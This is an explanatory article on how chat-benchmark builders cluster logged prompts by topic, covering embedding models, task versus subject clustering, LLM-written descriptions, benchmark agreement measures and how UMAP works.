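# Embedding-Based Topic Clustering for Chat Evaluation Prompts

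## Why chat benchmarks cluster their prompts

A chat benchmark ranks chatbots by the quality of their answers to open-ended requests, such as debugging a script, planning a trip or writing a short story. Many benchmarks take their prompts from a prompt log, a record of what real users typed to a chatbot. A log can hold a million conversations, but a benchmark usually has room for only a few hundred prompts. One common way to choose them is topic clustering, in which software groups the logged prompts by subject and the benchmark's builders draw a few from each group. How they draw the prompts determines how much of the score comes from coding, writing, mathematics or everyday questions.

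### From a prompt set to a ranking

In most automated chat benchmarks, every model under test answers the same fixed set of prompts. Another large language model (LLM), called the LLM judge, compares each answer with one baseline model's answer and picks the one it prefers. Using a single baseline reduces the number of judgments. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing 22 models with one another on 750 prompts takes 173,250 judgments, while comparing them all with a single baseline takes 16,500.

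A model's score is its win rate against the baseline, which is the average result over all prompts, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Models are ranked by this score. Arena-Hard-Auto, a widely used benchmark first released in 2024 with 500 prompts, uses a more elaborate method. Its judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, in case it favours a position, and grades its preference on a five-point scale so that a heavy loss lowers the score more than a narrow one. A statistical model then converts the 1,000 verdicts for each tested model into a score. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of testing one model at $20.

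The simple win rate is an average over prompts, so it weights the win rate in each subject by that subject's share of the prompts, called its domain weight. Suppose model X wins 70% of comparisons on coding, 50% on everyday questions and 30% on creative writing, while model Y wins 55% on each. If the benchmark is 60% coding, 30% everyday questions and 10% creative writing, X wins 60% overall and Y wins 55%. If each subject has a third of the prompts, X falls to 50% and Y stays at 55%, so the ranking reverses even though neither model's answers have changed.

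### Why the prompts come from logs, and why a random draw disappoints

Early chat benchmarks used prompts that researchers wrote or collected from older datasets. MT-Bench has 80 hand-written examples. AlpacaEval has 805 tasks, but *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 20 that ask for a recipe, and others are as easy as naming the capital of Australia. Experts can write much harder questions, but this is expensive. Li and colleagues cite a cost of more than $120,000 for the 500 multiple-choice questions of GPQA, a science test. A fixed public set also becomes less useful over time, because its questions end up in the training data of later models.

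Logs avoid much of this. Visitors to LMArena, a public site (originally Chatbot Arena, and renamed Arena in January 2026), type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site doesn't suggest prompts. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). WildChat, the log used to build the WildBench benchmark, contains a million conversations. New requests keep arriving, and nobody has to pay an expert to write them.

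Drawing 500 prompts at random is the simplest way to sample a chat log, but the sample will have the same defects as the log. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that about 2.1% of LMArena prompts are a form of "hi", so a random 500 would contain about ten greetings, which give a judge almost nothing to compare. Stock test questions also recur, and about 30% of the prompts analysed in *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) are about software. A random sample can also miss rare subjects. A subject that makes up 0.2% of the log will appear once on average in a sample of 500, and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

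### Embeddings, clusters and topic models

To sample prompts by subject, the builders need to know each prompt's subject, but a raw log has no reliable subject labels. Embeddings are the usual way to supply them. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. The five prompts below have invented embeddings of three numbers each. Real embeddings are far longer (1,536 numbers in the model that Chiang and colleagues used), and their individual numbers rarely have a plain meaning.

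| Prompt | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Fix the bug in this Python loop | (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) |
| Why does my JavaScript function return undefined? | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) |
| Write a poem about autumn | (0.1, 0.9, 0.0) |
| Give me a short verse on falling leaves | (0.2, 0.8, 0.0) |
| hi | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means they point in the same direction. The two coding prompts score 0.99 with each other, as do the two requests for verse. The Python prompt and the autumn poem score 0.22, and the greeting scores below 0.14 with every other prompt.

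A cluster is a group of prompts whose embeddings lie close together. This log has two clusters, code and poems, and "hi" belongs to neither. HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, can leave "hi" unassigned as an outlier prompt. k-means assigns every point to one of k groups, so with k set to 2 it would put "hi" with the code or the poems. In a real log with thousands of greetings, the greetings would probably form their own dense cluster.

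A topic model is any method that finds the recurring themes in a collection of texts. Older ones work from word counts, which is awkward for short prompts: the two coding prompts above have no word in common. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, instead treats topic modelling as a clustering of embeddings, on the assumption that texts on the same topic are similar in meaning. BERTopic is now the standard open-source tool for the job in this line of work, and it covers steps 2 to 5 of the full pipeline:

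1. Prepare the log. Builders remove duplicates and whatever else the benchmark cannot use, often including non-English prompts and conversations of several turns. Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Arena Explorer*, kept about 52,000 English prompts from the summer of 2024.
2. Embed every remaining prompt.
3. Reduce each embedding to a few numbers. In very long embeddings the nearest and the farthest neighbour are almost equally far away, which makes dense regions hard to find. UMAP, the usual method, compresses the embeddings while trying to keep near neighbours near. Chiang and colleagues went from 1,536 numbers to 5.
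4. Cluster the reduced embeddings, usually with HDBSCAN. With a minimum size of 32 prompts per cluster, Chiang and colleagues found 600 clusters.
5. Name each cluster. BERTopic extracts words that are frequent in the cluster and rare elsewhere; many builders also show a handful of the prompts to a language model and ask it for a title.
6. Filter out prompts and clusters that make poor test material. BenchBuilder, the pipeline behind Arena-Hard-Auto, does this with a quality score, the number of criteria from a list of seven that a language model says a prompt meets.
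7. Sample a set number of prompts from each cluster that remains. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Arena-Hard-Auto has two prompts from each of 250 clusters.

Topic modelling proper ends at step 5. The last two steps are choices about what the benchmark is for.

### Three measures of a finished benchmark

Builders usually check a new benchmark against a reference ranking, most often the one from LMArena's human votes. They commonly use three measures, and an invented example with four models illustrates all three. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. Builders calculate these by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the judge's verdicts at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score changes.

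| Model | Benchmark win rate | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 (59–65) | 1250 (1240–1260) |
| B | 60 (57–63) | 1180 (1170–1190) |
| C | 50 (47–53) | 1210 (1200–1220) |
| D | 40 (37–43) | 1175 (1165–1185) |

Spearman correlation compares the order of the models in two rankings and ignores the gaps between their scores. It runs from -1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The benchmark's order is A, B, C, D and the reference's is A, C, B, D, so B and C are each one place off. The formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank and n is the number of models. With S = 2 and n = 4, the correlation is 0.8.

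Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals on the benchmark do not overlap. Four models make six pairs, and only the intervals for A and B overlap, so separability is 5/6, or 83%. This calculation does not use the reference, so a benchmark can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order.

Confidence agreement uses the intervals from both the benchmark and the reference. A pair of models scores +1 if both separate it and put the same model ahead, -1 if both separate it but disagree on the order, and 0 if either fails to separate it. In the example, A–C, A–D and C–D score +1, and B–C scores -1. A–B scores 0 because the benchmark cannot separate it, and B–D scores 0 because the reference cannot. The average over the six pairs is 2/6, or 0.33, which is much lower than a Spearman correlation of 0.8.

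Li and colleagues define confidence agreement as an average over all pairs, as above. The first public account of the method, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* by LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, counts only pairs that the reference can separate, which would turn 2/6 into 2/5. The published figures seem to follow the LMSYS version. An average over all pairs could not exceed separability, the share of pairs that the benchmark separates, but Li and colleagues report a confidence agreement of 90.9% for Arena-Hard-Auto and a separability of 87.4%.

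The two measures can differ widely. In the same comparison, MT-Bench had a Spearman correlation of 89.9% with LMArena's ranking but a separability of 22.6%. Its scores put 20 well-known models in roughly the right order but did not distinguish most pairs of them with confidence.

### Three things "diverse coverage" can mean

Builders who cluster their prompts generally say that they want diverse coverage. The phrase can stand for at least three aims.

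One reason chat benchmarks cluster their prompts is to match what users ask. Lin and colleagues drew WildBench's tasks at random from a filtered pool so that the shares of its task categories would stay close to those in WildChat. The tasks match WildChat only in subject matter, because the filtering had already removed every task that all the rating models rated easy. Even a sample that matches a chat log closely doesn't necessarily represent the public. Chiang and colleagues, for example, expect LMArena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

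Another aim is to represent every topic, however rare, by drawing the same number of prompts from each cluster. A common measure of balance is normalised entropy, which is 1 when all topics have equal shares and 0 when one topic has all the prompts. Shares of 60%, 30% and 10% give 0.82. The result depends on how the clustering divides topics, though. If coding splits into forty clusters and poetry into two, equal draws per cluster give coding twenty times as many prompts as poetry.

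Builders may also mainly want to tell models apart, and some topics do this much better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts per cluster. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Choosing prompts that separate models matters all the more because these benchmarks are small. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the models' results against the baseline differ. They calculate that detecting a 55-to-45 edge takes 617 informative prompts. Even with the best baseline they tried, only about 61% of prompts were informative, so the benchmark would need about 1,000 prompts. The version of Arena-Hard-Auto they studied has 750.

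Even coverage and the power to separate can come apart. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) measures both, for machine-generated problem sets in machine learning, corporate finance and personal finance. The new sets had a normalised entropy near 1 in all three fields, well above existing benchmarks. They separated models best in two fields and second best in personal finance, where a less evenly spread set did better. (Separability there means the average spread of the models' accuracies, not the share of non-overlapping intervals.)

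These aims require different samples. In the invented log from earlier, 60% of prompts are coding, 30% are everyday questions and 10% are writing. A 300-prompt benchmark that matches this use needs 180 coding prompts, 90 everyday questions and 30 writing prompts. One that weights the subjects equally needs 100 of each. If all the models handle everyday questions about equally well, a benchmark meant only to tell the models apart should include hardly any of those questions.

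The best direct evidence of the conflict comes from *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), which sampled from about 100,000 monthly requests to T-Tech's internal language models. Many of the requests were built from templates. The paper measured diversity as the average distance in wording between sampled prompts, and faithfulness as the Jensen–Shannon distance between sample and traffic, which is 0 when the two have the same make-up. A random sample matched the traffic's mix of internal services almost perfectly, with a distance of 0.001, but its diversity was only 0.653 because it kept the near-duplicates. Repeatedly adding the prompt least like those already chosen raised diversity to 0.944 but also raised the distance to 0.683.

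Tsymboi and colleagues' own sampler groups requests by template and gives each template places in proportion to the square root of its traffic, so a template with 10,000 requests gets ten times as many places as one with 100. Diversity reached 0.953 and the distance fell to 0.281. Their description of this as better coverage with no sacrifice of representativeness is too generous, because 0.281 is far better than 0.683 but still much worse than the 0.001 of a random draw.

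## Turning prompts into embeddings

A raw prompt log contains repeated questions, many languages, pasted source code and follow-up messages that make little sense on their own. Builders clean the log before they compute embeddings, and this cleaning affects which clusters can form and how many prompts each one holds.

### Preparing the log

Most builders remove duplicate prompts because identical prompts have identical embeddings, so a question that enough people repeat can form a dense cluster by itself. In about three months of LMArena data, Jung and colleagues found 205 near-identical prompts asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". Some heavily repeated prompts did form separate clusters. If a benchmark draws two prompts from every cluster, a repeated question with its own cluster gets as many prompts as a whole area of chemistry.

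Deleting exact copies only partly helps, because a version with one extra word remains and has almost the same embedding. Deletion also removes the record of how often people make each request, so a sample meant to match real use will contain too few of the most popular requests.

Tang and colleagues kept only English prompts to make clustering easier, since an embedding model may otherwise group some prompts by language instead of subject. However, this reduces or removes topics that are more common in other languages. In *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's system for studying how people use its Claude models, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly.

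Language filters can also remove English prompts by mistake. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected more than 229,000 prompts that software developers typed to coding agents. They checked 2,000 doubtful language labels by hand, and in most cases the detector had misread English instructions mixed with code. Without such a check, most of the prompts that an English filter wrongly removes will be coding prompts.

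Builders must also decide how much of a conversation to embed. The first turn usually makes sense by itself. A later turn such as "now make it shorter" doesn't mention a topic, so its embedding will lie near other requests to shorten things, whatever the text was about. Embedding the whole conversation restores the context, but a chat that moves from tax law to a birthday speech gets a single embedding that may represent neither topic well.

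*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) uses a language model to extract each separate concern from a chat, with one or two neighbouring turns as context. The extractions matched human annotations with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The pipeline then removes repeats within each chat, so that a customer who repeats a concern doesn't make a cluster look denser than it is. If a benchmark will show models only the first turn, however, it makes sense to cluster just that turn.

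Long prompts and pasted code are harder to deal with. Baumann and colleagues deleted all code blocks, then dropped every prompt with fewer than 30 or more than 1,500 characters left, and finally removed duplicates. They wanted the embeddings to reflect what the developer was asking for and not the syntax of the pasted code. This is reasonable for a study of what developers want, but it would have side effects in a benchmark:

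- "Fix this:" followed by forty lines of Python shrinks to nine characters and drops out.
- "Why does this function return undefined?" is long enough to stay. But if two developers ask it about different functions, their prompts are now identical and only one survives.

Baumann and colleagues' counts imply that about 63,000 prompts, a little over a quarter of the total, reached the clustering step. Part of the loss is harmless, because they also removed automatic system messages and records of interruptions.

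Dropping long prompts also risks skewing the mix of tasks. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes the Russian-language benchmark POLLUX, argues against it because some tasks need length. Debugging prompts, for example, have to include the code, so a length limit lowers their share before clustering.

Even when long prompts are kept in the dataset, the embedding model may process only the beginning of each one. Every model has a maximum input length, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The widely used all-mpnet-base-v2 cuts its input after 384 tokens by default. If a user pastes a long article and then types "summarise this in three bullet points", the embedding represents only the opening of the article and leaves out the request.

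### From text to vector

EmbeddingGemma 2, a small open model from Google, is one example of an embedding model (Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). It splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of 512 numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In each layer, every token's vector takes in information from the tokens before and after it, so "Python" ends up with different numbers next to "loop" than next to "zoo".

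The model then averages the token vectors, a step called mean pooling. It converts the average into a vector of 768 numbers and scales that vector to a length of 1. Some other models use the last token's vector instead of an average.

Averaging gives long passages a lot of influence. In a prompt with a 20-token request and a 980-token article, 98% of the averaged vectors belong to the article. The transformer layers can compensate by letting the request affect the article's vectors, but full compensation isn't guaranteed. *Eye of Judgement* reports the expected pattern with a different model, multilingual-e5-base. As prompts got longer, their embeddings reflected the content more and the task less.

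The model learns which texts belong together from pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training raises the similarity of each pair and lowers the similarity of texts that don't match. This is contrastive learning, and in its basic form the model minimises the following loss for each pair:

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the matching pair, each s⁻ is the similarity to a text that doesn't match, and τ is a small constant that exaggerates the differences. If τ is 0.1, the matching pair scores 0.8 and a single non-matching text scores 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the non-matching score to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.002.

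Which texts count as similar therefore depends on where the training pairs come from. Vera and colleagues use pairs from sources such as question answering, sentence similarity, code retrieval and web search. For much of the training, their model also copies the embeddings of a larger Google model. In most search and question-answering pairs, the two texts share a subject. A query about volcanoes matches a passage about volcanoes, largely regardless of whether the user wanted an explanation, a quiz or a poem. This is probably a large part of why ordinary embeddings capture a prompt's subject better than its task.

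### Choosing an embedding model

The usual benchmark for embedding models is MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests them on clustering, search, classification and several other tasks. In April 2026, Microsoft released Harrier, a family of open models. The largest averaged 74.3 over the 131 tasks in MTEB's multilingual version, up from a previous best of 72.3. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's open models led the RTEB search benchmark on 30 November 2026.

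| Model | Numbers per embedding | Input limit (tokens) | Multilingual MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 768 | 8,192 | 61.4 |
| Harrier 270M | 640 | 32,768 | 66.5 |
| Harrier 0.6B | 1,024 | 32,768 | 69.0 |
| Harrier 27B | 5,376 | 32,768 | 74.3 |

The figures for Harrier come from Microsoft. Among commercial models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 produces embeddings of 3,072 numbers by default, reads up to 8,192 tokens and covers more than 100 languages, according to The Decoder's *Google unifies text, image, video, and audio in a single vector space*. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) is a much smaller open model that supports at least 119 languages and scores 67.7 on the multilingual tasks.

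Vector length matters less for clustering than it may appear from the table, because builders usually compress the embeddings to a handful of numbers afterwards. Embeddings for a million prompts take about 3 gigabytes at 768 numbers each and 21 gigabytes at 5,376, assuming four bytes per number. Many recent models let users shorten each vector by keeping only its first part. EmbeddingGemma 2's score on code-related tasks falls from 78.7 with all 768 numbers to 76.2 with the first 256 and 71.4 with the first 128.

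A higher input limit is more useful because it keeps the request in a long prompt from being lost, although a very long prompt still becomes a single vector. Language coverage matters only if the builder keeps prompts in other languages.

Small differences in MTEB scores are a poor reason to choose one model over another. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that no model is best on every task and that the ranking depends heavily on how the scores are combined. In Google's figures, for example, EmbeddingGemma 2 scores higher than its predecessor (61.36 to 61.15) when every multilingual task has equal weight, but lower (53.82 to 54.31) when every type of task has equal weight. A good average over many kinds of text also does not show that a model will group chatbot prompts in the way a benchmark builder needs.

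In practice, many pipelines still use all-mpnet-base-v2, an older and fairly small model that runs cheaply. Tang and colleagues used it for Arena Explorer, their tool for browsing LMArena topics, and Baumann and colleagues used it in 2026. It was a strong model for its generation. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) lists it at 57.78 on the original MTEB, less than two points behind the best model in the same list. (Scores on the original MTEB are not comparable with those in the table above.)

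Tang and colleagues tested how much the choice of embedding model matters for chatbot prompts. They ran their pipeline on a sample of 10,000 prompts, once with all-mpnet-base-v2 and once with OpenAI's newer text-embedding-3-large. With the older model, the clusters about AI were placed in one very large category, "Tech Programming". With the newer one, AI formed its own category, and the categories were more even in size.

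Neither result is plainly wrong, because a question about training a neural network is about both programming and AI. Tang and colleagues leave the choice to human preference. But in a benchmark that draws equally from every category, the choice determines whether AI gets its own share of the prompts.

The experiment is small and has no reference labels to show which grouping is more accurate. The source of the difference is also unclear. The pipeline forms its broad categories by clustering the names and descriptions of the narrow ones, so the two models could have embedded the prompts differently, or only the names and descriptions.

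### Subject matter and task

One difficulty is that a prompt has a task as well as a subject, and grouping prompts by task can produce different clusters from grouping them by subject. "Write a poem about Python", "debug my Python script" and "explain Python to a ten-year-old" share a subject but test quite different abilities. A benchmark could cover hundreds of subjects and still consist mostly of requests for explanations.

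*Instruction Embedding* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples comparing ordinary text embeddings with embeddings trained to represent the task.

| Pair of requests | Text embedding | Task-focused embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Give the main idea of an article / give the gender of a blog post's author | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Write a rhyming poem of at least five lines / write a limerick about a given noun | 0.32 | 0.83 |

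The ordinary embedding represents summarising an article and identifying an author's gender as nearly the same request, but two requests for verse as only loosely related. This is partly because both requests in the first pair begin "Tell me the" and concern a text the user supplies. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Li, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark of 47,161 instructions in 1,353 task categories, taken mainly from three public datasets used to train chatbots. Most categories are pairs of a verb and a noun, such as "write story", which covers stories on any topic. Software found the verb and noun in each instruction and merged synonyms. GPT-4 then checked the labels, which led to the removal of about 13% of the instructions. In a manual check of one instruction from each of 100 categories, 93% of the labels were correct.

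Their clustering test uses 3,291 instructions from 145 categories. k-means divides the embeddings into 145 groups, and the adjusted Rand index measures how well these groups match the labelled tasks. It looks at pairs of instructions. If T is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, A and B are the numbers of pairs that each grouping puts together, and N is the number of all possible pairs, then

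adjusted Rand index = (T − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N)

The term AB/N is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1, and random grouping scores about 0.

A sensible clustering by subject can score worse than chance against labels based on task. Consider four prompts: a poem about autumn, a poem about Python, a summary of an article on autumn and a summary of an article on Python. The labels pair the two poems and the two summaries, while the clustering pairs the prompts that share a subject. No pair is grouped together in both, so T is 0, while A and B are 2 and N is 6. The index is (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67), or −0.5.

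Li, Shi and colleagues tested three language models. BERT is an older model that cannot follow instructions well, Llama 2 is a general text generator, and Vicuna is a version of Llama trained to answer users. They embedded each instruction first by itself, then inside a prompt that asks about its meaning and inside one that asks which task it represents. They also fine-tuned BERT and Llama 2 by contrastive learning, treating instructions from the same task category as matching pairs.

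| Model | No prompt | Meaning prompt | Task prompt | Fine-tuned, with task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Vicuna | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.53 | not tested |

A prompt asking for the task helped the two larger models a lot. Without it, Vicuna tended to start carrying out the instruction, so its internal state reflected the beginning of an answer. BERT did slightly worse with the prompt, probably because it could not use it. Fine-tuning had the largest effect and worked even without the task prompt, with BERT reaching 0.88 and Llama 2 0.75. The training included difficult non-matching pairs that share a verb or a noun, such as writing a story and writing a letter, and results were worse without them.

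The scores near 0.9 should be read with some caution. The test categories differ from the training categories, but the same verb-and-noun rule produced both, so the models may have partly learned to find the main verb and its object. Real users often state no task at all ("python list index out of range") or ask for several things at once. The benchmark has no multi-step instructions or multi-turn conversations.

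The low starting scores are not typical of a modern clustering pipeline either. BERT and Llama 2 need further training to become sentence-embedding models, and the test included none of the models that benchmark builders commonly use. The closest was a BERT model fine-tuned on Wikipedia sentences without task labels, which scored 0.47. A current embedding model may do better.

In another experiment, directly relevant to building benchmarks, they clustered a test set of 1,336 instructions and picked a small representative subset. They then measured how far a model's score on the subset was from its score on the full set. For LongChat, ten prompts chosen with task-focused embeddings gave an error of 7.8%, against 12.1% for the better of two alternatives. With 100 prompts, the advantage disappeared (3.7% against 3.5%).

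A builder who wants to know whether chatbots are reliable on medicine, law and history needs to cluster prompts by subject rather than by task. *ClusterFusion* (2025) argues that text clustering in general is underspecified until someone decides which aspect of the texts matters. In the standard pipeline of embedding and clustering, the embedding model's training data determines that aspect.

Some embedding models accept a short instruction along with the text, which can be used to specify the aspect, but the gains can be modest. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) tried ten variations of the instruction per model on statements about policy problems and found that its score rose by at most 0.080. Vicuna's increase from 0.12 to 0.53 was much larger, although it was on a different measure and Vicuna was not trained to produce embeddings.

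### Describing the request before embedding it

The more common remedy is to change the text rather than the embedding model. A language model writes a one-line description of the request in each prompt or conversation, and the pipeline embeds that description instead of the original.

In Clio, a well-known source of this approach, the person running the analysis chooses a question, such as what task the user wants the assistant to perform, and a Claude model answers it for every conversation. Clio then embeds the answers and groups them with k-means. Tamkin and colleagues note that the question controls which conversations end up close together, so the clusters follow topics if the question is about the overall topic and prompting style if it is about how the user prompts.

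A description can differ considerably from the original text. In the public WildChat log, one user pasted a question about which grievance the American colonists did not have against England. The description turned this into a request for answers to multiple-choice questions about colonial history, and the conversation went into a cluster of multiple-choice questions on history and politics. An embedding of the original would more likely have placed it among other texts on the American Revolution. Another user asked "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm", which became a clear request for ways to reduce GPU use when fine-tuning a large language model. A description can therefore also remove differences in spelling, grammar and length that are unrelated to the request.

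Descriptions also solve several of the preparation problems. They are short enough for an embedding model with a low input limit to process in full, although the language model that writes them still has to process the whole prompt. Pasted code or articles also no longer dominate the average. Clio's descriptions leave out personal details, which was one of the main reasons for the design. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the descriptions.

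Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for reading and describing them. At that rate, describing a million conversations would cost about $450.

Errors in the descriptions carry over into the clusters. In a manual check of 200 conversations, 96% of the descriptions were accurate. Half of these conversations came from a set that safety software had flagged as possibly harmful. In the ordinary half, which is closer to what a benchmark would use, 93% of the descriptions were accurate. Most failures occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the description left out some requests.

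Tamkin and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio formed its clusters and then assigned them to 20 known subject categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, which is encouraging for builders who want to keep prompts in other languages. But Claude had written the test conversations to fit the categories, so they were probably tidier than real ones. Testing the pipeline as a whole also doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from describing the conversations first. The best controlled evidence that naming the task helps is still the experiment by Li, Shi and colleagues, whose task prompt does something similar inside the model.

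Jung and colleagues applied the method to LMArena prompts, citing Clio as one of their inspirations. They had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts would not be clustered together merely because they used the same words. Since every description was in English, prompts in different languages could share a cluster. Their clusters group prompts by topic, whereas Clio's task clusters group them by the task requested.

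A description also leaves out any detail its question doesn't cover. "Debug a Python script" can describe a prompt about a missing bracket or one about a fault that appears only when two processes run at once. The two prompts look alike after embedding, so the builder has to judge their difficulty by other means. Very general descriptions can put much of the log into a few clusters such as "write code", while very specific ones cause prompts to be grouped by subject again.

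*Eye of Judgement* used Llama 3 8B to write a short definition of each prompt's task, such as "debug code" or "paraphrase text". It embedded the prompt and the definition separately, then joined the two vectors end to end to keep the information from both. BERTopic grouped the combined vectors into 4,500 clusters.

When both vectors have a length of 1, the cosine similarity of the joined vectors is the average of the two separate similarities. The examples from Li, Shi and colleagues illustrate this, although their embeddings came from other models. The article and blog-post requests would score (0.99 − 0.03)/2, or 0.48, and the two requests for verse would score (0.32 + 0.83)/2, or 0.58. The requests for verse are now slightly closer to each other than the other pair. A builder who cares more about the task could give the definition's vector a larger weight.

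Newer methods rely less on embeddings. *CALLIOPE* (2026) groups AI conversations without them, and *ClusterFusion* uses them only for guidance. In *ClusterFusion*, a language model proposes a list of topics and then assigns each text to one of them. This method had the best accuracy on all five datasets in its tests. In those tests, the assignment step was already nearly as good as it could be, and the quality of the clusters depended mainly on whether the model had proposed the right topics.

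## Finding clusters with UMAP, HDBSCAN and k-means

BERTopic usually clusters embeddings with UMAP followed by HDBSCAN, and the main alternative is k-means. The choice affects how many clusters a subject such as coding gets and whether some prompts can enter the benchmark.

### Why density is hard to measure in 1,536 dimensions

HDBSCAN needs clearly different distances to find dense regions, but the distances between long embeddings may hardly differ. If embeddings pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity of two embeddings of n numbers would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 5 numbers, the standard deviation is 0.45, so some pairs would be close and others would point in nearly opposite directions. For 1,536 numbers, it is 0.026, so about 95% of pairs of embeddings of length 1 would be between 1.38 and 1.45 apart.

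Density estimates are even more sensitive to small differences in distance, because density is the number of prompts per unit of volume, and the volume of a sphere in n dimensions grows with the nth power of its radius. A sphere with a 10% larger radius has 1.6 times the volume in 5 dimensions, but more than 10⁶³ times the volume in 1,536.

The problem is milder in practice because real embeddings are not random, and two prompts on the same subject score well above 0. UMAP depends on this structure. It assumes that the prompts lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

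### How UMAP compresses the embeddings

UMAP works in two phases, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe as building a graph and then laying it out. The graph links each prompt to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting called n_neighbors. Each link has a weight:

weight = exp( −max(0, d − ρ) / σ )

Here d is the distance from a prompt to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. UMAP sets σ separately for each prompt so that the prompt's weights add up to log₂ k.

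With k set to 4, the weights must add up to 2. A prompt in a crowded region might have neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. UMAP sets σ to 0.16, which gives weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. A prompt in a sparse region, with neighbours at 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, gets a σ of 0.49 and the same weights, because UMAP measures closeness relative to each prompt's surroundings.

UMAP calculates a weight for the link between two prompts from each prompt's side, and these weights, a and b, can differ. It combines them as a + b − ab, so weights of 0.54 and 0.30 become 0.68. If only one prompt has the other among its nearest neighbours, the link keeps that prompt's weight.

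In the second phase, UMAP gives every prompt a position in the smaller space, for example five numbers. It starts from a rough layout based on the graph's overall structure. Then it repeatedly pulls linked prompts together and pushes each prompt away from a few others chosen at random, in smaller and smaller steps. The goal is for closeness in the layout to match the weights in the graph. UMAP converts a distance D in the layout into a closeness v between 0 and 1:

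v = 1 / (1 + a·D²ᵇ)

In this formula a and b are constants that control how tightly prompts can pack. If both are 1, a distance of 0.5 gives a closeness of 0.8 and a distance of 3 gives 0.1. For a pair with link weight w, the penalty for a mismatch is

w·log(w/v) + (1 − w)·log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

If a pair of prompts has a weight of 0.9, moving them from a distance of 3 to a distance of 0.5 cuts the penalty from 1.76 to 0.04, so UMAP draws them together. If the pair has no link, the same move raises the penalty from 0.11 to 1.61, so UMAP pushes them apart.

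Builders use UMAP instead of t-SNE, an older method for drawing maps of data, partly because it is faster. On 200,000 word embeddings, UMAP took 6 minutes and a standard t-SNE program took 4.7 hours. A faster version of t-SNE took only 11 minutes, but at the time it could not produce more than two dimensions. UMAP's running time barely rises with the number of output dimensions, so using five or twenty is practical.

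### What n_neighbors and the random seed change

The n_neighbors setting determines the scale of the structure UMAP captures in the log. McInnes and colleagues explain that low values preserve fine detail but tend to break the data into many disconnected pieces, while high values capture the broad structure and average out small features. If a topic has only 10 prompts and n_neighbors is 50, each one has at least 41 links to prompts on other topics. The links to distant prompts are weak, but together they can merge a small topic into a larger one.

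Using too few neighbours can also make UMAP show groups that aren't in the data. McInnes and colleagues ran it with few neighbours on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, and the layout showed structure that came only from chance. The effect weakens as the dataset grows, and they advise particular care with fewer than 500 points.

The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. UMAP uses random numbers to search for neighbours and to choose which prompts to push apart, so two runs with different seeds give different layouts. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't make the layout more accurate.

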